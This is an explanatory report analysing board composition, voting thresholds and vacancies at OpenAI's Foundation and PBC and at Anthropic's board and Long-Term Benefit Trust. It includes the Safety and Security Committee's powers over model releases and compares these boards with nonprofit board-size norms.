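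Filling seats took longer after Summers left. The OpenAI Foundation announced Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Vince, who runs the bank BNY, eight months later. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the appointments as preparation for an IPO, possibly in 2027. It is unclear whether either man took Summers's seat or the company cut it and created new ones. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, followed seven weeks after the bankers. Unlike them, he was appointed under a deadline.

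### Who elects and removes the company's directors

The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint PBC directors and the power to remove them. It keeps these powers for as long as it holds the shares. They are separate from its ordinary stake, which was 26% of the company in October 2025. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell all of its ordinary stake and still choose the board.

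Other shareholders can also remove PBC directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which cites the company's charter, removal takes two thirds of the shareholders' votes, and the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine.

If the two-thirds requirement applies to all the stock, shareholders would find it hard to meet against the Foundation's wishes. At the October 2025 shareholdings, they would have needed the votes of about 90% of the shares the Foundation did not own. Microsoft, with roughly 27% of the company, could have stopped them by abstaining. Even a successful campaign would only create vacancies, which the Foundation would fill. The Foundation still could not safely ignore the shareholders, since they could remove three more directors a year later.

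### What the attorneys general require

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its restructuring, because both can challenge what a charity does with its assets. The California Attorney General (2025) set out conditions in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Delaware's conditions, summarised in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025), are largely the same. The conditions in this table concern the composition of the two boards.

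| Requirement | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The chair of the Safety and Security Committee sits on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's | From the restructuring | Kolter |
| A second Foundation director stays off the PBC's board | One year after the restructuring, so October 28, 2026 | Christiano, appointed September 9 |
| A majority of the PBC's directors are independent | None stated | Eight of the nine are not employees |
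| The PBC's audit, compensation and nominating committees consist only of independent directors | None stated | Excludes Altman |

The two states worded the second requirement differently. Delaware asked for at least two Foundation directors who do not serve on the PBC's board, and Christiano's appointment plainly met that. California asked that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" meant already in office in October 2025, one of the existing directors should have given up a PBC seat. OpenAI seems to have expected this at first, since it wrote that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation. The more natural reading is that the condition exists to ensure two directors have no duty to the company's investors, and a newcomer serves that purpose at least as well.

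Neither the California memorandum nor Delaware's announcement sets a minimum size for either board, a quorum, or a deadline for filling a vacancy. The only date they contain applies to directors who sit solely on the Foundation's board, and it has passed. If Christiano resigned, OpenAI would again have only one such director, and the conditions set no deadline for replacing him.

Read literally, the conditions would allow very small boards. The Foundation would need two directors who stay off the PBC's board. The PBC could have a single director, if that director was independent. If Altman stayed on, two of his eight current independent colleagues would be enough for an independent majority, so the other six could leave without breaching the condition. Everything else depends on the bylaws, or on Delaware's defaults where the bylaws don't set a rule. With eleven authorised seats, the Foundation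 would have a default quorum of six. The PBC, with nine, would have a default quorum of five.

The independence requirement could still matter if OpenAI lists its shares. Like Anthropic, it would probably be a controlled company, exempt from Nasdaq's independence rule, but California's condition would still apply. The condition's weakness is that the PBC's board decides which of its members are independent. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI already counts some directors as independent even though they have business ties to it through other organisations.

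### Two thirds of the directors who are not employees

Until the restructuring, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors to agree, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a summary of court documents in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. The newsletter attributes the analysis to David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk at the 2026 trial, but does not quote the bylaw, so its exact wording remains uncertain.

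Altman is the only employee on the PBC's board. The table compares the reported rule with a simple majority vote of the whole PBC board, including Altman, assuming everyone attends. An "ally" is a non-employee director who votes to keep him.

| Non-employee directors | When | Votes to dismiss, two-thirds rule | Votes to dismiss, simple majority | Allies Altman needs, two-thirds rule | Allies Altman needs, simple majority |
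|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | If one more joins | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | Since July 2026 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | October to November 2025 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | November 2025 to July 2026 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

At three of these four sizes, the supermajority makes no difference when everyone attends, because excluding Altman's own vote against dismissal roughly cancels out the higher fraction. The present size is the exception. Four directors could have dismissed Altman in June, but six votes have been needed since Vélez and Vince joined. If OpenAI had moved an existing director off the PBC's board in September instead of appointing Christiano, seven non-employees would remain and five votes would be enough.

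The rule has a larger effect when directors are absent, because under Delaware's defaults three votes can pass a motion on a nine-seat board. If the reported rule counts every non-employee director in office, dismissing Altman takes six votes no matter how many directors attend, so an absence has the same effect as a vote to keep him. If it counts only those present, a smaller number of directors could still dismiss him at a poorly attended meeting.

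The decision to dismiss Altman has also moved from the Foundation's board to the PBC's. If a simple majority of the present Foundation board, six of eleven directors, could dismiss him, he would need five allies to keep his job. On the PBC's board he needs three. Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board, so they have no vote on his dismissal.

Shopifreaks gives a different figure, reporting that in May 2026 Altman needed only two other directors to block his dismissal. Among the six non-employee directors, two allies would have left four votes against him, exactly the two thirds needed to dismiss him. Two allies would have been enough only if the two-thirds requirement applied to all seven PBC directors, because dismissal would then have taken five votes and only four other directors would have remained. Either the newsletter or its source miscounted, or the bylaw includes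 Altman in the total.

Empty seats probably do not count toward the total, because they have no director. The bylaws could define the total differently, which would matter if several seats were empty. If the bylaws provided for nine non-employee seats and one was empty, six votes would be needed either way. With three empty, the requirement would be six votes if vacancies counted, meaning all the remaining non-employee directors, and four if they did not.

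Under the same rule, the non-employee directors could have dismissed Altman in November 2023 without Sutskever. Only three of the six directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, were not employees, so two of them would have met the two-thirds threshold. This assumes that their votes were sufficient and that the rule did not also require an ordinary majority of the board. A supermajority of outsiders protects a chief executive from a narrow majority only when outsiders fill most of the board, as they do now.

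### Going through the Foundation

The Foundation can avoid being blocked by the two-thirds rule by changing who votes. Suppose five of the eight non-employee directors want to dismiss Altman and three do not. Dismissal needs six votes, so they are one short. If the Foundation removes one of the three, seven directors remain and five votes are enough. If the eight are split four to four, removing two of Altman's allies leaves four votes out of six, which is also enough. The Foundation could appoint replacements afterwards.

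Whether the Foundation would remove a PBC director depends on its own board's votes, and nine of its eleven directors make up the PBC's board. With all eleven present, removal takes six votes. Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, can supply two, so at least four PBC directors must agree. Four PBC directors are too few to dismiss Altman at the company, but if Kolter and Christiano joined them, they could first vote at the Foundation to change the PBC's board and then dismiss him.

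This route opened only recently. In May 2026 the Foundation had eight directors and needed five votes. Kolter and four PBC directors could have supplied them, but four votes were already enough at the PBC. The Foundation became a real alternative for a group of four because both boards grew, and in particular because Christiano was appointed.

This is still a slower and more conspicuous way to dismiss someone. The directors would have to remove colleagues for their views on one question, explain this to two attorneys general, and hold a Foundation meeting that Altman, as a director, would be entitled to attend. Voting on two boards also leaves more time in which the group could lose a member, as happened in 2023, although the same six people could hold both meetings in one afternoon if the notice rules allowed it.

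### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has direct power over the release of AI models, is smaller than either board. OpenAI formed it in May 2024 with four directors: Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June. Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined when he became a director. That September Taylor and Altman left the committee, and Kolter became chair of the remaining four. Christiano's appointment brings the committee to five if D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are all still members.

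The California memorandum sets requirements for the committee's chair but no minimum membership or quorum. It refers to a September 2024 resolution for the committee's powers, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published the resolution. Under Delaware's default rule for committees, which counts only sitting members, three of the five members can meet, and two of those three can decide. The committee could keep its full authority even with a single member, whereas a PBC board with too many vacancies would lose its full authority under the default rules.

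If the committee has no members left or its vote is tied, the outcome depends on what kind of power it has. The memorandum provides for two different powers, an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and the authority to halt a release even when the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. An empty or tied committee would hold up every release if the company needs its approval, but would stop none if the company may proceed unless the committee objects.

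Published accounts differ on how much power the committee has over new models. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article, says the committee has the final say. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's safety framework the chief executive or a designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee can intervene. That looks more like a power to object. If so, a company in a hurry to release a model would have little reason to fill an empty committee.

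Three of the committee's five members also sit on the PBC's board, so Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's, cannot halt a release by themselves if everyone attends. If one of the other three left, the committee would be split two and two, and if a second left, Kolter and Christiano would have a majority. This count may exaggerate the division, because the memorandum requires committee members to consider only the mission, not investors' returns. But Christiano wrote when he joined that he did not think OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and members who do not share that view might well vote differently.

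The Foundation's board can change these numbers too. For example, adding Vélez and Vince to the committee would make the Foundation-only members two of seven. The memorandum requires advance notice to California of material changes to the committee's authority, but does not mention changes to its membership. Delaware must be notified of "significant changes in corporate governance," which might include membership changes. Replacing Kolter as chair would be harder because the chair cannot be a PBC director. Christiano is the only sitting director who could take over without giving up a PBC seat, and OpenAI would then need someone else to meet the requirement for a second Foundation-only director.

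### Stability or entrenchment

The case for the new arrangements starts from the crisis of 2023, when four votes out of six decided the outcome. A larger board depends less on any one member. If the number of votes required stays the same when directors are absent, a few directors also cannot dismiss the chief executive at a poorly attended meeting. OpenAI similarly says that its boards overlap to "avoid fragmented governance". If different people sat on each board, a dispute between the Foundation and the company could lead to repeated removals and appointments.

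Critics say the chief executive has become harder to remove. Shopifreaks cites figures from ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, showing that just over a third of S&P 500 companies used supermajority rules in 2024 and that the share was falling. It adds that most governance organisations regard such rules as a way to entrench management. The comparison is loose, because such figures usually concern shareholders' votes on charters, bylaws and mergers, not a board's vote on its chief executive. A board normally needs only a simple majority to remove a chief executive, so OpenAI's rule is more unusual than the ISS figure suggests.

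The critics have only a modest case against the two-thirds threshold itself. Requiring two thirds of eight directors instead of a majority of nine means Altman needs one fewer ally, and adding a ninth non-employee director would remove even that advantage. Their objection to the overlapping boards is stronger. The nonprofit is supposed to be able to discipline the company by replacing PBC directors, but the people who hold that power would mostly be voting on themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that the power is effectively meaningless if they end up loyal mainly to the company. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but says of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

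As a Foundation director, Altman also votes on who joins the boards that can dismiss him, unless he steps aside. He has only one vote in eleven, but directors he helped choose may be slow to oppose him, and he needs only three of the eight to side with him.

The Foundation could reduce the overlap by appointing more people who sit only on its own board. With four such directors instead of two, its board would have thirteen members and a majority would be seven, so three PBC directors instead of four would have to support removing a colleague. The Foundation would need ten directors who sit only on its board to outvote the company's nine.

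## Anthropic: an empty seat on the board and on the trust that fills it

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit choose their fellow directors. At Anthropic, the trustees of a separate trust elect four of the seven directors, so either the board or the trust can have vacancies. The board has had an empty seat since May 2026, and for about two of the following months the trust had only three of its five trustees.

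### Seven seats before the offering

Until Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, three groups of voters each elected part of its board. loops worked out the division from the charter then in force.

| Elected by | Seats | Directors in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common shareholders | 2 | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president) |
| Preferred shareholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
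| The Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

Preferred shareholders are investors whose shares carry extra rights. One of them is Spark Capital, where Razavi is a partner. The Amodeis are siblings and two of Anthropic's seven co-founders.

Liddell's place in the table is an inference. Anthropic did not say who had appointed him, and loops assigned him to the Trust by elimination. When Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined in April 2026, Anthropic said that Trust-appointed directors were now a majority of the board. That fits the inference, because without Liddell the Trust would have had only three of the seven directors.

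That majority lasted less than two months. Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent and the first director the Trust appointed, stepped down on May 22. loops presumes he had a conflict of interest. The seat was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic (2026) closed its share sale on November 20, apparently without having announced a successor.

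### Three votes against three

With all four of the Trust's directors in place, they could outvote the other three, but without Kreps each side has three directors.

Under the March 2025 version of Anthropic's charter, if a vote is tied and the chief executive is a director, he receives "an additional vote for the purpose of deciding the Deadlocked Matter". loops found the same rule in the charter as amended in September 2026. With six directors, a three-to-three tie therefore becomes a four-to-three win for the chief executive's side. Before Kreps left, the Trust's side would have won by the same margin.

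The table assumes that the Trust's directors all vote one way and the other three all vote the other way.

| Situation | Trust's directors present | Others present | Motion that only the Trust's directors support | Motion that only the others support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 4 | 3 | Passes | Fails |
| Full board, one Trust director absent | 3 | 3 | Fails | Passes on the extra vote |
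| One Trust seat empty | 3 | 3 | Fails | Passes on the extra vote |
| One Trust seat empty, chief executive has a conflict | 3 | 3 | Fails | Fails |
| One Trust seat empty, chief executive absent | 3 | 2 | Passes | Fails |

Even on a full board, if the other three directors all attend a meeting, the Trust's four directors have a majority only if they all attend too. If each of the four attended 90% of meetings, independently of the others, all four would be present at about two thirds of meetings.

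The fourth row reflects an exception in the charter that gives the chief executive no extra vote on a matter in which he has a conflict of interest or is otherwise "not disinterested". This exception probably applied in 2026, when Anthropic's board approved the special share that gives the founders their voting power, because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of them.

The exception gives less protection than it might seem to in the most obvious case, a vote to dismiss the chief executive. Suppose the Trust's three directors want to dismiss Amodei and the other three, including him, do not. He loses his extra vote but not his ordinary one, so the motion ties at three to three and he keeps his job. If he left the meeting, three votes from the remaining five directors would be enough to dismiss him under Delaware's default rule. With Kreps still in office, the Trust's four directors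 could have dismissed Amodei whether he stayed or left.

The three Trust directors have one defence against the extra vote. If the default quorum of four applies, they can prevent a meeting by staying away, though the other directors could do the same. If the bylaws set the quorum at three, neither side could stop the other from meeting.

Earlier versions of the charter also restricted the Trust's directors. For certain matters listed in a confidential agreement with investors, the board needed the approval of either the investors' director or at least 61% of the sitting directors. Three Trust directors on a full five-seat board would have been only 60%, so they could not have approved these matters on their own. According to loops, this rule is no longer in the charter, though the agreement with investors may have contained similar rights.

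All these counts assume that directors vote in two blocs, but there is no public evidence that they ever have. Directors owe their duties to the company, whoever elected them, and a drug company's chief executive and a Netflix co-founder need not agree about AI. Razavi, whom investors chose, could side with the Trust's directors against the founders. One director crossing over would decide the vote without a tie, so the counts show who would win only if directors voted by bloc.

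### The tie-breaking vote after the offering

Anthropic adopted a new charter for the share sale, but it is unclear whether the charter includes the tie-breaking vote. loops expected a further amendment before the offering closed, mainly to give the founders their special voting rights. 凤凰网 and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (a Reuters report on the October filing) both describe the board's rules in some detail, but neither mentions a tie-breaking vote.

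If the tie-breaking rule is still in force, the empty seat still lets the chief executive's side carry a motion that splits the board evenly. If Anthropic dropped the rule, a tied motion fails. The founders' side could then block the Trust's directors but not overrule them, and the vacancy would weaken the Trust much less.

The offering also changed who chooses the other three directors. Shareholders now elect all three in a general vote, and a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of that vote. Investors have therefore lost the separate seat that Razavi held, so these three directors are more likely to vote together.

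If the founders cannot form a majority, their share is voted in the same proportions as the ordinary shares, according to 凤凰网. Seven founders cannot tie unless someone abstains, but if one leaves, the other six could split evenly. Under this rule, the election would still produce directors. No comparable rule has been reported for the Trust's seats.

### A majority of the "authorized" members

Anthropic wrote in its registration statement that Class T directors will be a majority of the "authorized" members, which is correct whether or not Kreps has a successor. Its April wording, that they were a majority of the board, would have been false on the day it filed the statement.

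A company can be liable to investors for misleading statements in such a document, which may be why the drafters chose a word that refers to seats. But a reader who misses "authorized" could easily conclude that the Trust's directors already outnumbered the others.

The word "generally", earlier in the same sentence, also qualifies the Trust's authority to elect and remove these directors. The Trust can act alone on three of its four seats but may need someone else's approval for the other.

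### Electing and removing the Trust's directors

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus, reports that the Trust elects four directors but that one of the seats requires additional approval. According to 凤凰网, the board's nominating committee can refuse the Trust's decision to elect this "designated" director, or to remove them without alleging misconduct, and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

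The employees probably vote through Class E shares, a new class that the company issues to its staff but not its co-founders. These shares have no financial value and carry votes only on certain matters.

The requirement covers one seat, but the Trust needs that seat for a majority because it can freely fill only three others, the same number as the other side has. The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, as Mowshowitz put it, because they can block its choice for the designated seat, though they cannot fill the seat themselves.

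A refusal could leave the seat empty for a long time. The Trust has to find a candidate, and the committee has to consider them. If the committee refuses, the company has to hold an employee vote. If the employees also reject the candidate, the Trust presumably has to start again. No published account mentions a time limit for any of these steps. If each round took three months, two refusals would keep the seat empty for half a year before the Trust could propose a third person.

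Refusing a removal has a milder effect, because the director stays and the board keeps seven members. The Trust would then nominally have four directors, including one it had tried to remove.

It is unclear which of the four seats is the designated one. If it is the seat Kreps left, the committee and the employees now have a say in who replaces him. If one of the three sitting directors holds it, the Trust can fill the vacancy without asking anyone.

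KSL reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq would normally require independent directors to handle nominations, but a controlled company is exempt, and KSL attributes Anthropic's exemption to the Trust's power over the board. The Trust's control therefore allows the company's president to sit on the committee that can refuse the Trust's candidate. She could not refuse anyone alone unless she were its only member or its rules gave her a veto. Under Delaware law, the board normally appoints its own committees, so a side that controlled the board during a vacancy could influence who reviewed the next candidate.

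There is a reasonable case for the employee vote. The trustees elect their own successors, and without some check, a majority of them could replace most of the board at a company that expected to be worth about $1.5 trillion. Employees also know more about Anthropic than most outsiders do. Their cooperation matters regardless of the charter, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 when most of the staff threatened to leave. 凤凰网 suggests that Anthropic has formalized that kind of employee power.

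The objection is that the employees have interests of their own. Many own shares, and they may be loyal to the founders. They could also dislike a director who would delay a profitable product they had built. If the Trust exists to resist pressure from people with a financial stake, it is odd to let some of those people choose who fills its deciding seat.

KSL reports that once most of the co-founders have left and their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Under Delaware's default rule, a person who fills a vacancy on such a board serves until the next election for that group. A replacement chosen in a hurry could therefore stay for almost three years, compared with at most about one year on a board elected annually.

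### The Trust's own vacancies

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic's board chose the first five in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, and at least one seat has been empty most of the time.

| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
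|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First trustees take office | 5 |
| December 2023 | Jason Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Paul Christiano leaves | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| By early July 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; two of the first trustees leave | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

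*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, and the discussion below it cover the first two departures. The Trust had three members for about fourteen months after the departure of Christiano, the researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Anthropic then announced the appointment of Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It later added Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice.

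When the former Federal Reserve chair Bernanke joined the Trust on July 9, 2026, the other trustees were Fontaine, Cuéllar and Neil Buddy Shah, the chair. 杨 reported in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构* that Anthropic planned to add one more. But Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Kahn reports, leaving two places open until Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, filled one in October. Zinner found one place still vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus.

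Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. With four trustees, the Trust has to vote on about four renewals a year while also searching for a fifth trustee and a director. It is unclear whether a trustee whose term has ended stays in office until the others vote, as a Delaware director would. If the trustee does not, a missed vote could create another vacancy.

The company also has a role in choosing trustees. It says new trustees are selected "in consultation with Anthropic", and Zinner reports that the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee in advance. This gives the committee time to object, but nothing in his account suggests that it can block a trustee.

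How few trustees can act for the Trust is harder to determine. Zinner's account of the prospectus gives the majority vote required to appoint a trustee, but no quorum. The published descriptions of the Trust do not give one either, and loops noted in October that the trust agreement was not public. Delaware's rules for boards do not apply, because section 141 governs corporations and the Trust is not one.

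The missing rule could matter whenever places are empty. If a decision needs a majority of all five places, three trustees must agree, so when only three are in office they must be unanimous. If it needs a majority of those in office, two of the three are enough. With four in office, both methods require three votes. But if the Trust had a quorum of three and decided by a majority of those present, two trustees could elect a director even with four in office, if only three attended.

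Four trustees can also split two against two over a board candidate. That would leave the seat empty even if all four wanted to fill it, unless a court could appoint someone to break the tie.

Stokel-Walker quotes Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, who called giving such power to five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Two of the five places were empty last September, so three people held that power.

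### When the Trust could fill its seats, and when it did

Anthropic designed the Trust to gain influence gradually. In 2023 the board had five seats, and the Trust was to elect one director, then two, then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The company promised the Trust would elect a majority within four years.

Under the charter, the last step would take effect on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had raised about $13.7 billion by November 2024. If the board made its determination soon after the total passed $6 billion, the Trust could probably elect a third director by around the end of 2024. If the board waited until November, that right began in July 2025.

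| Trust seat | When the Trust could first fill it | When it did | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2023 | May 2024 | Kreps |
| Second | Probably during 2024 | May 2025 | Hastings |
| Third | Probably around the end of 2024, July 2025 at the latest on the figures above | February 2026 | Liddell, by inference |
| Fourth | February 2026 | April 2026 | Narasimhan |
| The seat Kreps left | May 22, 2026 | Apparently not by November 20 | None |

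The third Trust director may have been delayed because the board was full. Hastings had taken the last of its five seats, joining Kreps, the two Amodeis and Razavi, so a third Trust director would have had to replace a founder or the investors' representative. By spring 2026 the board had seven seats, and nobody had to leave. Zinner dates the Trust's right to elect four directors to the charter of February 2026, the month Liddell joined.

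Expanding the board from five seats to seven raised the number of directors the Trust needed to appoint for a majority from three to four. On a five-seat board, the Trust's third director would have given it a majority of three to two. Three directors are not enough on a seven-seat board, so losing Kreps ended the Trust's majority.

### A lapse or a careful search

Critics see the vacancies as a failure of oversight. loops wrote in October that the Trust "should really get on filling that vacant seat". Others had complained in 2024 that the Trust had not replaced Matheny or Christiano, and some want at least one trustee to work full time. The LessWrong post calling the Trust possibly powerless gives a reason to worry about even innocent delays. The Trust is supposed to act against people with enormous sums at stake, and a body that does not use its powers in quiet times may struggle to use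 them in a dispute.

Defenders reply that the Trust has not missed a deadline, because the charter gave it the right to elect directors from certain dates but did not require it to elect them then. Its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, about a year ahead of the four-year timeline Anthropic had publicly promised. Defenders also argue that a good search takes months. A candidate may have to sell shares in a competitor or wait out a restriction after leaving government. The trustees may also know of someone they could appoint in an emergency but prefer to wait for a better choice.

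Most of the early delays are defensible. Before 2026, the Trust's appointees would have been a minority of the board even with the next one seated, so waiting a few months did not change who would win a vote between them and the other directors. The third seat is the exception if the Trust could have filled it while the board had five seats, because that appointment would have given the Trust a majority more than a year earlier.

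The defence is weaker for the seat Kreps left. That seat has been empty for about six months, whereas the Trust filled the fourth seat about two months after gaining the right to it. The vacancy also moved the board from a Trust majority to an even split. Over the summer and autumn, Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public and rewrote the rules for electing its directors. A mission-minded majority might have wanted all its votes for those decisions.

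If changing the charter's provisions on the Trust still required 75% of the board, as it did in 2024, at least two of the Trust's three directors must have agreed to those changes. The Trust also had to consent to any conversion of its special shares into ordinary ones. The record therefore does not establish that the founders pushed the changes through with the chief executive's extra vote. The three directors may well have supported the new charter, and a fourth might have done the same.

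The Trust also had reasons to search slowly in 2026. It lost Cuéllar in August and was looking for new trustees as well as a director. Anyone joining a board just before a large share sale takes on legal responsibility for what the company tells investors, which probably put off some candidates and made others want more time. That explanation is less convincing now that the sale is over.

The offering has made an interim appointment less attractive. If the vacant seat is the designated one, the nominating committee could object to the appointment and later to the interim director's removal, and the Trust would have to persuade the committee or the employees each time.

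## How many directors nonprofits and AI developers have

Anthropic would have a small board even if its Trust filled the empty seat. It would then have seven directors, less than half the average at American nonprofits and fewer than most listed companies have. But the comparison depends on which organisations are included, and the most widely quoted averages come mainly from charities with a tiny fraction of an AI developer's money.

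### Board size at American nonprofits

BoardSource, which trains and advises nonprofit boards, has surveyed them since 1994. In its *Leading with Intent* (2017), 1,378 chief executives reported boards with an average of 15.3 directors and a median of 13. Some very large boards probably pull the average up. The median excludes vacant seats, so it is comparable with the number of sitting directors, not the number of authorised seats.

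| Group | Organisations responding | Average directors |
|---|---|---|
| Budget under $1 million | 552 | 13.1 |
| Budget of $1 million to $9.9 million | 620 | 16.9 |
| Budget of $10 million or more | 138 | 17.5 |
| Charities | 879 | 15.3 |
| Foundations | 111 | 13.5 |
| Associations | 122 | 16.9 |
| National or multistate organisations | 194 | 14.1 |
| International organisations | 90 | 13.8 |

Nonprofits in the middle budget group have, on average, almost four more directors than those in the smallest. Above $10 million the average rises by only another 0.6, but this group runs from local charities with $10 million to the largest institutions in the country, so the average could hide much larger boards at the top. The search firm Russell Reynolds Associates looked only at leading American nonprofits in *Who sits at the boardroom table?* and found an average of 30 directors and a range of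 12 to 68.

Fundraising probably explains part of that figure. BoardSource (2010) observed that large boards are common at older institutions whose directors mainly raise money, while a few devoted volunteers often govern a small community group. In the 2017 survey, about 95% of the charities raised funds but only 58% of the foundations did, and the foundations had about two fewer directors on average. This loosely fits the explanation, but foundations differ from charities in many other ways, so fundraising may not be the cause of the difference in board size.

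Boards have also been shrinking. The average board surveyed by BoardSource fell from 19 directors in 1994 to 15 in 2017, though BoardSource's *2017 Methodology* cautions that different organisations answered each time and that nobody tested the change statistically. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) reported a similar decline among health systems, whose average board went from 16 voting members in 2014 to 14 in 2024.

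### Who answers the surveys

BoardSource invited 22,708 people to take part in the 2017 study and also offered an open link, so nobody can calculate a true response rate. Chief executives who answer a long questionnaire about governance may well have better-organised boards than those who ignore it, but it is less clear whether their boards are larger or smaller.

The 2017 figures are also old. BoardSource ran the survey again between June and August 2026, and its *What is Leading with Intent?* says the first brief from the new survey covers board size. BoardSource's *Survey collection* describes the new sample as a non-random "convenience sample", meaning whoever chose to respond. Respondents received governance resources in return, which would appeal most to people already interested in governance.

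BoardSource's new sample has 468 public charities. Of those with a known income, 40% take in less than $1 million a year and 16% take in more than $10 million, according to its *Overview of LWI Participants*. The top group therefore has roughly 70 charities. BoardSource excluded foundations and will report on them separately, so the charity results will be of little use for understanding an organisation like the OpenAI Foundation, which is funded from its assets.

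### What the codes recommend

Most American guidance sets the minimum at about five directors. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance, which evaluates charities for donors, asks for at least five voting members as one of its standards for keeping boards active and independent. The 2015 edition of Independent Sector's *Principles for Good Governance* also recommended at least five members, except at very small organisations, so that a board can deliberate fully and hear different views.

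BoardSource also arrived at a minimum of five directors, with some reluctance. *Board Size* (2016) said an outsider could not recommend a standard size, but found it "difficult to imagine" that fewer than five people could have all the qualities a board needs. A year later BoardSource recommended at least five outright. It added that a board above the minimum is still too small if it struggles to stay independent of the chief executive or lacks the expertise to make good decisions.

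*Not-for-profit governance and management FAQs* (2025), from the accountants' body AICPA & CIMA, sets a slightly lower minimum of three to five members, most of them unrelated to one another. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, gave no number in its 2008 guidance, but warned that a small board may not represent a broad enough public interest and may lack necessary skills, while a very large one may have trouble getting down to business.

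Recommended maximums are rarer than minimums and vary more. The 2020 edition of the UK's Charity Governance Code, replaced in 2025, treated five to twelve trustees as typical good practice. It called for a board large enough to do the charity's work and to absorb changes in membership without much disruption.

In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Challenging Conventional Wisdom on Nonprofit Boards* (2023), leaders of One Acre Fund, a nonprofit that serves small farmers in Africa, put the practical maximum for a board at about eight, because they want every director to attend every meeting, prepare thoroughly and take part in the discussion. Their own board has never had more than six independent members and two staff directors. The article contrasts this with a median of 15 at other nonprofits, but in the survey it cites, 15 is the mean and the median is 13, which makes the contrast a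 little weaker.

All these minimums and maximums rest on practitioners' judgement. The surveys show only which sizes are common, and BoardSource warned against treating an average as a norm. Most nonprofits in the 2017 survey had more directors than the British maximum of twelve, so either the code's drafters or many boards could be wrong about what works.

The OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 had one more director than the usual recommended minimum. The three-member board that followed was smaller than most of the recommended minimums.

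A minimum of five also gives limited protection against vacancies, because a board with exactly five directors falls below it as soon as one leaves. Bylaws meant to keep at least five directors in office need to provide for six or seven.

BoardSource suggests that bylaws set a range for board size instead of an exact number, so that an unexpected departure does not put the board in breach of its own rules. This could make vacancies harder to see. Under a range of five to nine, for example, it may be unclear whether a board of six has three empty seats or none. In some places, such as New York, the choice between a range and an exact number also affects the quorum. A board could keep the flexibility and avoid the confusion by passing a resolution each year that fixes the number of seats within the range.

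### What a tax filing shows

American nonprofits above a modest size file a public yearly return with the IRS, Form 990, which reports the number of voting members on the governing body and how many of them are independent. Researchers can use it to check board size at the Allen Institute for AI, EleutherAI and METR, three American nonprofits that study or build AI systems. For-profit companies do not file Form 990, so researchers cannot use it for Anthropic or Safe Superintelligence, the start-up Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI.

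The count is for the last day of the organisation's tax year. For a nonprofit that uses the calendar year, the return is due in mid-May, and an extension can delay it until mid-November. The count may therefore be almost two years old by the time the next return appears.

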